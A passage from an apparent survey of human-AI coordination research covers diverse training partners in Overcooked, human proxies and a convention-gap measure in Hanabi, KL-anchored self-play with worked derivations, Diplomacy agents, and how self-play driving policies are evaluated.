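1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, saving each one before training, when it reaches half its final score, and at the end. This gives 96 partners.
2. Freeze these partners and train a new agent to score as well as possible with all of them.

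Because the partners cannot change, the new agent has to adapt to them. Partners from separate runs follow different conventions, such as passing on the left or on the right, and the saved versions have different levels of skill.

Strouse and colleagues also tried leaving out the earlier versions and varying the partners' network designs. The table gives average deliveries per game with three kinds of test partner.

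| Test partner | All saved versions | Finished versions only | Finished versions only, varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human proxy** | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| **Unfamiliar self-play agents** | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| **Untrained agents** | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

In a study with 114 people, teams that included a fictitious co-play agent made more deliveries than teams with agents trained by self-play, in a population, or with a human clone. People also preferred the fictitious co-play agents. Their preferences did not depend only on score, since they preferred agents trained with a clone to population agents even though the two made similar numbers of deliveries.

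The result does not show that human data are useless, because the agents trained with human data had only one partner, a clone made from half of the five games recorded per kitchen, while the fictitious co-play agents had 96. Strouse and colleagues suggest that combining varied partners with human-like ones might work better than either alone.

### Covering a convention or tolerating it

A varied set of partners could help because it happens to include the convention that people use, or because it teaches the agent to cope with unexpected behavior. The table mostly supports the second explanation. Adding unfinished versions more than doubled deliveries with the human proxy, and these versions mainly add clumsy or hesitant play. People in the study spent much of their time standing still, which self-play agents rarely do once trained.

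Strouse and colleagues measured how unequally each player used two pots, from 0 for equal use to 1 for using only one. Fictitious co-play agents scored 0.11 and people 0.14, while the other agents strongly favoured one pot. An agent could get a low score by learning the human habit of using both pots, or just by using whichever pot its partner had left free.

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) introduced CoMeDi, a method that trains partners to score badly with one another so that their conventions differ. It also takes steps to stop them from getting low scores by sabotage. The convention found by ordinary self-play worked well in half of the situations where conventions mattered, but agents needed other conventions for the rest. The researchers concluded that people follow several conventions, and that CoMeDi helps both by finding some of them and by making agents more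 robust when people depart from them. In the user study, CoMeDi was the only method to exceed the average score of 3.25 that people achieved with an expert human partner.

The reward also limits how much training partners vary. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), one kitchen offers both onions and tomatoes, but tomato soup takes many more moves. Self-play agents therefore all learn to make onion soup, and an agent trained with them disrupts the plans of a person who wants to make tomato soup. More training runs would not produce partners who make tomato soup, because it is a poor strategy under the training reward. The designer has to allow for preferences that the reward omits to include such partners.

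Human data can also widen the range of partners by helping to train a model that generates new ones. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) trains such a model first on simulated agents and then, if available, on a small number of human games. The human games influence which partners the agent practises with, but they don't have to supply every partner directly.

Work on varied training continued in 2026. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) exposes agents to varied, suboptimal partners and found that the benefits held when the agents played with 40 people. Scores with people were still generally lower than scores between agents, which the researchers attribute to differences in the players' experience. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies the kitchens as well as the partners, much as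 Carroll and colleagues had suggested. Its study of 73 people drew agents at random from eight training runs per method, so that one unusually good or bad run would not decide the result.

A high score in Overcooked may not reflect much coordination, though. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), pairs of people improved over repeated games as they worked out shared strategies, while scores for people paired with an agent stayed flat. The agent could do most of the cooking by itself. People gradually took over more of the deliveries, but the score did not visibly change. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) therefore put teams of two or three in kitchens where working alone is not enough for a high score.

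### When scores and preferences differ in Hanabi

In Hanabi, a player cannot make up for a confusing partner by doing all the work. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues had 29 people play three games with an Other-Play agent and three with SmartBot, a hand-written program, without telling them which was which. According to *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), SmartBot uses common human conventions.

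The difference in scores was not statistically significant (p = 0.709), though with only 29 participants the study could have missed a modest difference. People clearly preferred SmartBot, rating it higher on nearly every measure, including trust and how well they understood it. Shared conventions could explain this preference, since SmartBot's hints would make more sense to people who know the game, but the two agents also differ in many other ways.

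Experience with Hanabi correlated with higher scores in games with SmartBot (r = 0.25). The correlation was not significant in games with Other-Play (r = 0.19), but the two correlations are too close to show that experience helped more with SmartBot. Scores rose from the first three games to the last three, probably because people were learning.

*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) presents questionnaires meant to measure these opinions more systematically. They were developed using data from 409 people, 94 of whom played Hanabi with a person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent.

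### A benchmark with cloned partners

Studies with people are slow and hard to repeat. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) therefore built human proxies as standard test partners for Hanabi. They first cloned policies from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games on a public website, then improved the clones by self-play, with a penalty for moving away from the cloned behaviour.

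This second stage made the proxies much more reliable. The two-player clones had scored zero in 11% and 18% of games with copies of themselves, while the finished proxies scored zero in at most 0.1%. In games they had not trained on, the proxies' most likely action matched the human one 63% of the time, 3 to 8 percentage points below the rate for the original clones. The proxies gave hints about as often as people did, and had about as much information about the cards they played.

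The proxies and most of the data remain private so that developers cannot train on them. Developers get 1,858 two-player and 1,221 three-player games. They register their experiment in advance and receive one set of 1,000 test games. The table gives the initial two-player results.

| Agent | Human games used in training | Average score with proxies |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 |
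| Trained with a human clone as partner | Public set | 19.41 |
| Fictitious co-play | None | 14.01 |
| Other-Play | None | 13.91 |
| Clone improved by self-play with a penalty | Public set | 12.76 |
| Self-play | None | 10.16 |
| Clone | Public set | 2.12 |

The best result came from an agent that had used no human games, but more human data helped considerably. When Dizdarević and colleagues trained an agent with a clone made from the full private dataset, it scored 22.59, close to the 22.76 that the proxies scored with each other. The public set seems too small for current methods to learn the players' conventions well, so with this little data, the clearer communication that off-belief learning produces is more useful.

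Fictitious co-play did much worse in Hanabi than in Overcooked, despite having 144 training partners. One likely reason is that Hanabi allows far more conventions than a small Overcooked kitchen does, so a few dozen training runs cover only a small share of them. However, the result comes from a single trained agent.

Predicting people and playing well with them were also different skills. The plain clone predicted human actions better than any other agent in the table, yet had the lowest score. The agent trained with a clone as its partner was one of the worst predictors but had the second-highest score, because it had learned to respond to people, which it could do without acting like them.

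DeepSeek-R1, a language model, averaged 5.43 points with the two-player proxies, and 9.91 when its instructions described the players' conventions. Each average comes from only 100 games. *Are LLMs Generalist Hanabi Agents?* evaluated 17 models and found that the strongest averaged more than 15 points in games with two to five players. Experienced people and specially trained agents consistently scored above 20.

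Scores also depend on the proxy. The level 4 off-belief agent had scored only 16.76 with Hu and colleagues' proxy. The newer proxies trained on different data and with extra self-play, which probably makes them better at recovering when a partner does something unfamiliar. A low score with a plain clone may therefore be partly due to the clone's weakness.

### Measuring conventions through failed plays

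A score does not show which conventions a team uses, or whether it uses any. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, developed the measure that Fukushima and Puphal later used to compare people with off-belief agents. It compares actual failures with those predicted from the literal content of the hints and the cards in view:

convention gap = average predicted failure rate − actual failure rate

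In one example, hints have established that a card is red or blue and is a 2, 3, 4 or 5. The red pile has reached 1 and the blue pile 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 would succeed. The player can also see one red 2, one red 3, one red 4 and one blue 3 in the partner's hand and the discard pile. The other cards in the player's own hand arrived after the hints, so they provide no further information. This leaves eight possible cards:

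| Possible card | Copies not in view | Playable? |
|---|---|---|
| Red 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Red 3, red 4 and red 5 | 1 each | No |
| Blue 2 | 1 | No |
| Blue 3 | 0 | No |
| Blue 4 | 2 | Yes |
| Blue 5 | 1 | No |

Three of the eight are playable, so the predicted failure rate is 5/8, or 62.5%. If players in this position fail 10% of the time, the gap is 52.5 percentage points.

Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap approaches zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, players use only what they have seen and been told, and the partner's choices depend on the hidden cards only through the literal information they reveal. Every arrangement of the deck that fits the game so far is then equally likely, so the calculated failure rate is correct. In about two million simulated plays that met these conditions, the gap was −0.01 points.

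The results for real and simulated teams were very different:

| Plays by | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with human partners | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People with AI partners | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| Rule-based agents with one another | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

The rule-based agents mostly avoided risk. In 82% of their plays, the hints and visible cards already guaranteed success, so the gap was zero regardless of what the partner intended.

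The gap for people playing with AI depended heavily on the program. Two of the three programs chose hints to elicit particular actions from the person, and the gaps with these were 24.1 and 20.2 points. The third, Outer, did not reason about intentions in this way, and the gap with it was only 6.2 points. People took similar literal risks with all three, but their plays failed 34% of the time with Outer, compared with 14% and 18% with the others. The difference persisted when the same people played with different programs.

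The contrast was even sharper for cards that no hint had pointed to. When people played such cards with a human partner, 22% of the plays failed, compared with a predicted 69%. With an AI partner, 84% failed, compared with a predicted 72%. This is what one would expect if people read meanings into the AI partners' actions that were not there. But the two sets of games come from different players and websites, so other differences may contribute.

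A positive gap can arise without a shared convention. In simulations, a partner who simply preferred to hint at playable cards raised the gap to as much as 15.5 points. A larger gap is also not necessarily better. The program that did the most to interpret people's hints had a gap of 16.9 points on its own plays and failed 15% of the time, while the more cautious programs had gaps of zero and almost never failed. Positive and negative gaps in different situations can also cancel out, and game logs may omit information such as chat between players.

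### Hints that point to another card

The gap between predicted and actual failures grows from 1.6 points at level 1 of off-belief learning to 21.7 at level 5. Agents at higher levels make plays that look riskier under a literal reading of the hints, so predicted failures rise from 7.8% to 24.1%, but actual failures fall from 6.3% to 2.4%. Fukushima and Puphal traced three quarters of the gap at level 5 to the habit of playing a card immediately after the partner names its colour. Under the literal reading, these plays would be expected to fail 41% of the time, but they fail less than 1% of the time.

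When Fukushima and Puphal blocked these immediate plays, the level 5 agents' average score fell from 24.10 to 22.07. The agents often played the same cards a turn later. When eight common types of high-gap play were blocked one at a time, the drops in score added up to 0.77 points, while blocking all eight together lowered the score by 1.84. One convention can thus partly replace another, which makes it hard to judge a convention's importance by removing it alone.

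Level 5 agents average 24.16 points with their own copies, compared with a human average of 18.52. Part of this difference comes from games in which people lost all three lives and scored zero. Counting the cards already played in those games would raise the human average to 20.3. Yet people have a larger convention gap, mainly because they hint at one card to tell a partner to play another.

This technique, which players call a finesse, relies on an agreement about which other card to play. In the clearest cases, someone played a card that no hint had pointed to, immediately after a colour hint about a different card. Based only on the literal information in the hints, 70% of these plays would be expected to fail, but only 6% did. Plays that followed a colour hint about another card made up 2.6% of human plays and 0.3% of level 5 plays. For these plays, the gap between the expected and actual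 failure rates was 61 percentage points for people and 14 for level 5.

Fukushima and Puphal suggest that the training method may prevent agents from learning the finesse. If agents at one level never use a hint about one card to refer to another, agents at the next level have no reason to read such hints that way. The people in these games could learn the finesse from their community, which teaches its conventions, so casual players may rely on it far less.

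### What cloned players preserve

If people rely on rare conventions, a proxy may miss those conventions even when it closely resembles people overall. Fukushima and Puphal tested this by training one clone on 1,700 human games and, for comparison, another on 1,700 games by level 5 agents. Neither clone could play properly with a copy of itself, so they paired each with a level 5 agent. The table gives the convention gap in percentage points for three kinds of play.

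| Situation | People | Clone of people |
|---|---|---|
| Card played after a colour hint about another card | +61.3 | −5.7 |
| Card played after a number hint about another card | +41.1 | −8.1 |
| Newest card played without any hint about it | +48.8 | −32.0 |

The clone did learn the common convention of playing the newest card right after a colour hint about it, with a gap of 59.9 points. Fukushima and Puphal attribute the losses to how rarely the other situations appear in the data. The comparison clone kept most of the level 5 pattern when trained on the same amount of data, and came closer to it with 20,000 games.

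The human clone's low figures may reflect a mismatch with its Level 5 partners as well as a failure to learn. Level 5 agents hardly use finesses, so even a perfect copy of a human player would make mistakes if it treated their hints as finesses. Real people also failed more often than predicted when they played unhinted cards with AI partners. The comparison clone did not have this problem because its partner followed the conventions the clone had learned.

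The proxies in the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge may preserve more human conventions, since they learned from far more games and then improved through self-play, but Fukushima and Puphal did not test them. The challenge's checks compare overall averages, which could look normal even if a proxy never used a finesse, because plays that follow a hint about another card make up only about 4% of human plays. If the proxies have lost this convention, the score of 21.04 for off-belief learning could overstate how well it would do with the people whose games the proxies copied. Dizdarević and colleagues say the proxies still need to be validated in direct games with people.

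## Anchoring self-play to human behaviour

Clones of human players reproduce many of their conventions but often play badly, while self-play agents play well but develop their own conventions. Anchoring is the main attempt to combine human conventions with strong play. The developer clones a policy from human data, freezes it as the anchor, and trains a second policy by self-play, with a penalty, weighted by λ, for departing from the anchor.

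### Reward minus a penalty

Take one situation in which the learner has to choose an action. Let π(a) be the learner's probability of taking action a, τ(a) the anchor's probability, and Q(a) the expected payoff of a given how the other agents behave. The usual measure of the distance between the two policies is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

KL(learner, anchor) = Σ π(a) log(π(a) / τ(a))

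The sum runs over all actions, and the logarithm is natural. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The learner maximizes

Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ × KL(learner, anchor)

The best policy follows in three steps, which *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) sets out for language models:

1. Q(a) equals λ log exp(Q(a)/λ), so the objective can be rewritten as −λ Σ π(a) log[π(a) / (τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ))].
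2. Let Z be the sum of τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ) over all actions, and let π*(a) = τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z. These values add up to 1, so π* is a policy, and the objective becomes λ log Z − λ × KL(π, π*).
3. The first term does not depend on the learner. The second is never positive and is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the best policy.

The learner therefore takes each action with the anchor's probability multiplied by exp(payoff/λ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. If one action's payoff is λ higher than another's, the learner's odds of choosing it over the other are about 2.7 times the anchor's. With a very large λ the learner copies the anchor, and with a very small one it takes whichever action has the highest payoff. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that the formula has the form of Bayes' rule, with the anchor as the prior and the payoffs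 as evidence.

When two actions have the same payoff, the learner chooses between them in the same proportions as the anchor. This matters when the reward omits something people care about. For example, if the reward is the same whether a car drives forwards or in reverse, and the anchor reverses one time in a thousand, the learner will too.

### The reversed penalty

KL is not symmetric, and some researchers use it the other way round:

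KL(anchor, learner) = Σ τ(a) log(τ(a) / π(a))

If the anchor gives every action some probability, the best policy is now

π(a) = λ τ(a) / (μ − Q(a))

where μ is a number above the highest payoff, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) shows that the tree search in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by self-play, approximately solves this problem, and *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives both solutions side by side.

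The first penalty discourages actions that people rarely take and rules out any that the anchor never takes. The reversed penalty discourages the learner from dropping actions that people do take. It grows without limit as the learner's probability of taking such an action approaches zero, so that probability always stays above zero, even when the action is a mistake. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this property to prove that a language model trained with the reversed penalty still gives some wrong answers. In tests on mathematical reasoning, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that the first penalty worked better, probably because the reversed one keeps a model's choices more random than is useful.

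### How strong the anchor has to be

Suppose that the anchor for the two-driver game keeps right 90% of the time. If the other driver keeps left with probability y, keeping left pays y and keeping right pays 1 − y. Under the first penalty, the learner's probability x of keeping left satisfies

x / (1 − x) = (1/9) × exp((2y − 1)/λ)

Each driver's best x rises with the other's, so at an equilibrium both drivers have the same x. Setting y = x and solving for λ gives

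λ = (2x − 1) / (log(x / (1 − x)) + log 9)

A keep-left equilibrium needs an x above 1/2. In that range the right-hand side is largest at x ≈ 0.90, where it equals 0.182. For any larger λ the equation has no such solution, so the keep-left equilibrium no longer exists. The same steps for the reversed penalty give

λ = x(1 − x)(2x − 1) / (x − 0.1)

which is largest at x ≈ 0.74, where it equals 0.144. The table shows the stable equilibria on either side of these thresholds.

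| λ and penalty | Human convention | Opposite convention |
|---|---|---|
| **0.1, KL(learner, anchor)** | Right over 99.99% of the time | Left 99.96% of the time |
| **0.1, KL(anchor, learner)** | Right 99.1% | Left 88.5% |
| **0.25, KL(learner, anchor)** | Right 99.8% | None |
| **0.25, KL(anchor, learner)** | Right 97.9% | None |

At λ = 0.1, the anchor makes the human convention more likely but does not guarantee it. Under the first penalty, drivers who repeatedly respond to each other end up on the left if both start by keeping left more than 64% of the time, compared with 50% without an anchor. If starting points are spread evenly, both drivers start above the threshold 13% of the time with the anchor and 25% without it. A developer who saw one anchored run end on the right therefore could not conclude that the next would.

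At λ = 0.25, even if two drivers begin by always keeping left, their probability of keeping left falls to 86%, then 66%, 29% and 2% as they respond to each other.

These thresholds do not carry over to other settings. Doubling the payoffs doubles the thresholds. An anchor that keeps right 99% of the time lowers the first threshold to about 0.12, and one that keeps right only 60% of the time raises it to about 0.34. In a large game nobody can calculate the threshold, so developers have to find a suitable λ by experiment.

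A developer can also start with a strong anchor and then weaken it. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (2020) analyses a related effect in small coordination games, where an equilibrium can disappear as agents choose more randomly. If the agents' interests are aligned, enough randomness from even one of them moves both to the less risky equilibrium, and they stay there after the randomness is removed. In the driving game, training at λ = 0.25 and then lowering λ to zero would similarly leave both drivers on the right, since keeping right is still an equilibrium without the penalty.

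### Diplomacy before anchoring

Researchers developed anchored self-play largely through Diplomacy, a seven-player board game. Players move units around a map of Europe and try to control a majority of its 34 supply centres. All players submit orders at once, and a unit can support another player's attack. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk, so they must infer one another's plans from moves. If nobody wins outright, a player's score is the square of the number of centres they hold, divided by the sum of everyone's squares. Seven equally good players would each average 1/7, or 14.3%.

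Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained DORA, the first agent for no-press Diplomacy to use no human data. They played one agent against six copies of another. The opponents included SearchBot, which looks one turn ahead using networks trained on human games. They also trained an agent that started from human-trained networks and continued with self-play.

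| Lone agent | Six copies of | Lone agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human-initialized agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-initialized agent | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Human-initialized agent | 2.2% |

These results are what one would expect from incompatible conventions, and a difference in skill cannot by itself explain them. A stronger agent should score above 14.3% among six copies of a weaker one, but neither DORA among six SearchBots nor SearchBot among six DORAs did so. The two runs of DORA differed only in their random seed, yet each did badly among copies of the other. An order to support an attack works only if it exactly matches the attack, so players who expect different units to lead will fail even when they want to cooperate.

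DORA had some success against human-like opponents, scoring 22.8% against six copies of DipNet, a weaker agent that imitates people. But SearchBot scored 49.4% against the same opponents.

The human-initialized agent did much better among human-like players, so the starting point influenced which equilibrium training reached. To get this result, the researchers also had to stop training early and keep the network that proposed moves fixed during self-play.

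### Anchored search and the tournament

AlphaStar, a 2019 program for the strategy game StarCraft II, had already used a penalty of this kind to aid exploration and keep its strategies varied. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) had also used one, in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, to make play more human. In their method, piKL, a Diplomacy agent takes up to 30 likely actions per player from a cloned policy on each turn and estimates how good each combination would be. It then repeatedly adjusts every player's policy toward a higher payoff minus λ × KL(learner, anchor).

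At λ = 0.1, the agent predicted human orders about as accurately as the clone and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of the clone. At λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% more than the same kind of search without an anchor and was about 6% better at predicting people. DORA predicted only 29.1% of human orders.

Jacob and colleagues also prove that the final policy's KL from the anchor is at most D/λ in the long run, where D is an upper bound on the reward. This bound is loose in the driving game. There D is 1, and always keeping left has a KL of log 10, or about 2.3, from the anchor, so the bound excludes that policy only if λ is above 0.43. The keep-left equilibrium already disappears at a λ of 0.18.

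Their method changed how an agent searched during a game but not how it had trained. Bakhtin and colleagues added self-play training in 2022 and called the resulting agents Diplodocus. Instead of using a single λ, the search draws each player's λ from a range, here 0.0001 to 0.1, to represent people who keep more or less closely to common play. The agent acts with λ = 0.0001, except on the first turn, when it uses 0.01 to produce more human-like openings.

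Diplodocus thus hardly penalizes its own departures from human play. It follows human conventions mainly because it models the other players as following them. Similarly, in the driving game, if the other driver has a strong anchor and keeps right 90% of the time, a driver with no penalty does best by keeping right.

Bakhtin and colleagues tested their agents in a population of other programs and in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each tournament game had one agent and six people, who knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. BRBot, a comparison agent, trained against models that imitated people but had no penalty on its own play.

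| Agent | Use of human data | Score among programs | Score among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Anchor | 28% | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Anchor, weaker for some simulated players | 29% | 26% |
| BRBot | Clones as opponents | 18% | 23% |
| DORA | None | 13% | 13% |

Diplodocus-High ranked first among the 43 participants who had played at least five games, and DORA ranked 32nd. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which. Each picked a Diplodocus agent as the strongest, and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

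The tournament is good evidence for using human data, because the gap between Diplodocus and DORA is large compared with the standard errors of 3 to 4 percentage points. It is weaker evidence that anchoring is the best way to use that data, because the gap between Diplodocus and BRBot is not large compared with those errors. The results among programs favour anchoring more clearly. An agent that started from cloned networks but trained without a penalty scored only 15% in those games, and its predictions of human moves got worse during training.

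### Hanabi with human partners

*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied anchoring to Hanabi, starting with about 240,000 two-player games from the website BoardGameArena. A clone trained on these games scored 19.72 when playing with copies of itself. An agent trained to partner this clone can learn to exploit its flaws, for example by giving an odd hint that happens to make the clone play better but would confuse a person.

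Their method, piKL3, uses an anchor at three points:

1. Build better models of people. Search anchored to the clone generates 250,000 new games, with λ varying around 1, 2, 5 and 10 to represent different skill levels. A new network learns to imitate these games. With its own copies it scores from 21.81 at λ = 10 to 22.66 at λ = 1.
2. Train a partner for these models. The agent learns to choose the action with the highest Q(a) + λ log τ(a), where λ is 0.1. This is the most probable action under the first penalty's formula. An action that people take 1% of the time must be worth about 0.39 points more than one they take 50% of the time.
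3. Search during play. The agent simulates the results of its possible actions, now with its own trained policy as the anchor and λ = 2. A few simulated steps are often enough to expose a severe mistake in an unfamiliar situation. The large λ keeps the agent to its trained policy when the options have similar values.

In the first experiment, 56 volunteers each played one game with a human expert, one with piKL3 and one with an agent trained to partner the plain clone without any anchor. The average scores were:

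| Volunteers | With a human expert | With the unanchored agent | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All 56** | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |
| **17 beginners** | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| **23 intermediate players** | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| **14 experts** | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |

Both agents did better overall than the human experts, but the difference between the two was well within the margin of error. Experts did best when playing with one another. Hu and colleagues attribute this to a few well-known sets of conventions in the expert community, whose members mostly play on websites other than the one that supplied the training data.

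In the second experiment, experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games. They averaged 22.23 points with piKL3 and 21.21 with the unanchored agent (p = 0.097), and reached a perfect score in 32% of games with piKL3 and 23% with the unanchored agent (p = 0.058). Neither difference was statistically significant at the 5% level. Both agents used human data, so the experiment tests only what the three extra steps add, and it cannot separate their effects.

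### Later anchors and the choice of λ

*Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (2023) uses a language model to turn a written instruction into a reference policy that anchors self-play, so it needs no game records. Different instructions led Hanabi agents to two different strategies that people commonly use, and people coordinated much better with the agents when they knew the instruction. This method suits conventions that someone can put into words. *SPACeR* (2025) and the experiments of Cornelisse and colleagues also apply anchored self-play to driving.

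A common objection is that λ trades skill against conformity, so an agent can be strong or human-like but not both. Dizdarević and colleagues provide the most detailed test of this, using the reversed penalty in two-player Hanabi. They trained eight agents from the same clone, each with a different value of λ. They weighted the reward by 1 − λ and the penalty by λ, so their values of λ are not comparable with those above. The table shows results for six of the agents, each over 5,000 games with copies of itself. The clone predicted 67.4% of human actions.

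| λ | Human actions predicted | Perfect games | Games scoring zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.7% | 143 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 43.3% | 247 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 57.1% | 1,351 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 63.4% | 1,821 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 65.6% | 1,564 | 3 |
| 0.70 | 66.8% | 1,166 | 113 |

Strengthening the anchor from 0 to 0.20 improved both prediction and play. Human games contain good strategies that self-play may not find, so conforming to human behaviour conflicts with skill only above 0.20. At 0.70, the agent was slightly more human-like but lost all its lives far more often.

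The agents with λ of 0 and 0.01 scored higher than the clone when each played with copies of itself, but did badly when paired with the clone. They had left the human convention even though training started there. In the two-driver game, agents that start on the right would have no reason to leave. Hanabi agents may leave because human play is not exactly an equilibrium, or because early training is unreliable. All the agents moved away from the clone in the first few updates, and those with a strong enough anchor moved back. Dizdarević and colleagues attribute the initial move to estimates of future reward that the agents were still learning from scratch.

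Diplodocus avoids part of the trade-off by using a large λ for some simulated players and a small one for itself. The designer still has to choose how closely the simulated players keep to the anchor. Accuracy on held-out human games is a useful guide, but it does not measure how well people can work with the agent.

### Situations missing from the human data

Logs contain no evidence about off-path situations, so an anchor cloned from them may be confident there without good reason. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, found that common kinds of cloned anchor can make training slow and unstable and lead to poor policies. They fixed this in simulated movement and hand-manipulation tasks by using non-parametric anchors, which can remain uncertain far from the recorded data.

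When the stakes are high, the reward can often correct a clone's confident mistake. For example, at the junction where side-road cars always wait, a cloned main-road driver might keep going 99.9% of the time if a car pulled out. Braking earns a reward of 1 and keeping going earns −10. Under the first penalty with λ = 0.25, the learner almost always brakes, and braking remains the likelier choice until λ reaches about 1.6. Under the reversed penalty with the same λ, the learner keeps going and crashes 2.3% of the time, because the penalty stops it from dropping the clone's preferred action.

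However, the reward does not determine how people would respond to a car that pulls out. In self-play, other trained agents respond instead, and they may behave differently from people.

The anchor may instead spread its probability widely because it cannot predict what people would do. If it gives left and right equal probability, the penalty acts as the entropy bonus discussed earlier and does not favour the human convention at any value of λ.

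*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) makes a broader version of this objection. An imitator that is properly uncertain about how a person behaves cannot rule out many strange actions, so it gives them some probability. The penalty for taking those actions is then small, and a learner can gain by taking them if they earn a high reward. The paper proposes a pessimistic imitator, which gives little probability to anything the person might never do. Sometimes this leaves no acceptable action, and the agent must stop and let a person decide. That may be practical for an office assistant, but not for a car in the middle of a junction, which cannot wait.

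### Human mistakes and mixed habits

An anchor also reproduces the errors of the people it imitates. If an error lowers the reward, training can remove most of it. The driving anchor keeps left 10% of the time, but at λ = 0.25 under the first penalty the learner does so only 0.2% of the time. Dizdarević and colleagues saw a similar improvement in three-player Hanabi. Their clones scored zero in 66% and 76% of games with copies of themselves, and anchored self-play reduced this to at most 0.34%.

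Some of a clone's errors come from the cloning rather than from the people it imitates. Jacob and colleagues found that adding anchored search to a chess clone raised its accuracy at predicting the moves of players rated around 1900 from 53.2% to 54.3%, probably because strong players look ahead and the clone alone does not. Errors that the reward does not penalize are harder to remove. If people habitually drive too close to the car in front, and the simulator penalizes only collisions, the learner will tend to do the same.

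Anchoring deals only partly with data that mix several conventions. In the earlier pooled-data example, where 70% of encounters come from keep-right places and 30% from keep-left places, two independent clones choose different sides 42% of the time. With such a clone as the anchor and λ = 0.3 under the first penalty, both learners settle on the right and choose different sides only about 3% of the time. However, they would also keep right where people keep left. Hu and colleagues suggest anchors that adapt to each person over repeated games, which could help with a regular partner but not with a driver the agent meets once.

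A useful anchor may need a lot of data, which Hu and colleagues call the main limitation of their method. With the small public dataset of the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge, anchored self-play did far worse in two-player games than off-belief learning, which uses no human games. In three-player games it averaged 14.03 points, more than an agent trained to play with a clone (11.89), but the challenge had no three-player off-belief agent for comparison.

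## Driving learned without human data

Anchoring requires recordings of people, which are expensive to collect and reflect local habits. Several groups have instead trained driving policies by self-play, with a map and a reward but no recorded driving. Their results help show which road conventions self-play produces on its own.

### How researchers test driving policies

Researchers test these policies in simulators, and the results depend heavily on what controls the other cars. The simplest choice is to have the same policy drive every car, but a policy can then pass the test with any consistent convention, including driving on the left in France.

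Many benchmarks use rule-based drivers instead, usually the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). An IDM car follows the middle of its lane and sets its acceleration to

a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

where v is its speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the vehicle in front and s* the safety margin. The constants a and δ set how hard the car accelerates and how sharply it eases off near the target speed. With δ = 4, a car at half its target speed, with a gap of twice the safety margin, accelerates at 0.69a. If the gap shrinks to half the margin, it brakes at about 3.1a. The formula responds only to the vehicle in front, so it contains no convention about who goes first at a junction.

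In log replay, the other road users repeat recorded human paths and cannot react to the tested car. If the tested car stops where the recorded driver kept going, the car behind drives into it. A replayed driver also cannot slow down to let someone in, so log replay cannot show how people would respond to an unfamiliar driving habit.

Researchers often count at-fault collisions, which the tested car caused, separately from other collisions. Cornelisse and colleagues found that policies trained on 50,000 maps without demonstrations collided in 8.7% of log-replay scenarios but were at fault in 4.9%. Policies trained on only 10 maps were at fault in 46.2%, which is a failure to learn rather than a different convention.

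Assigning fault itself requires a convention about responsibility. Qiu, Saviolo and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation*, blame car i for hitting car j if

(p_j − p_i) · f_j > ℓ_j / 2

where p_i and p_j are the cars' positions, f_j is the direction in which car j points and ℓ_j is its length. In words, car i is at fault if it is behind car j by more than half of j's length. If neither car is clearly behind, both are at fault. This rule blames the car behind even when the car in front has just cut in.

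*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) compared the test settings on 1,000 busy scenes recorded by Waymo, a self-driving car company. A policy scores zero for a scene if it causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its goal. Otherwise, its score depends on how smoothly it drives and how well it keeps to its lane. The table gives average scores out of 100.

| Policy | Among self-play cars | Among IDM cars | In log replay |
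|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-play** | 59.5 | 46.7 | 38.8 |
| **Rule-based planner** | 29.1 | 24.0 | 20.6 |
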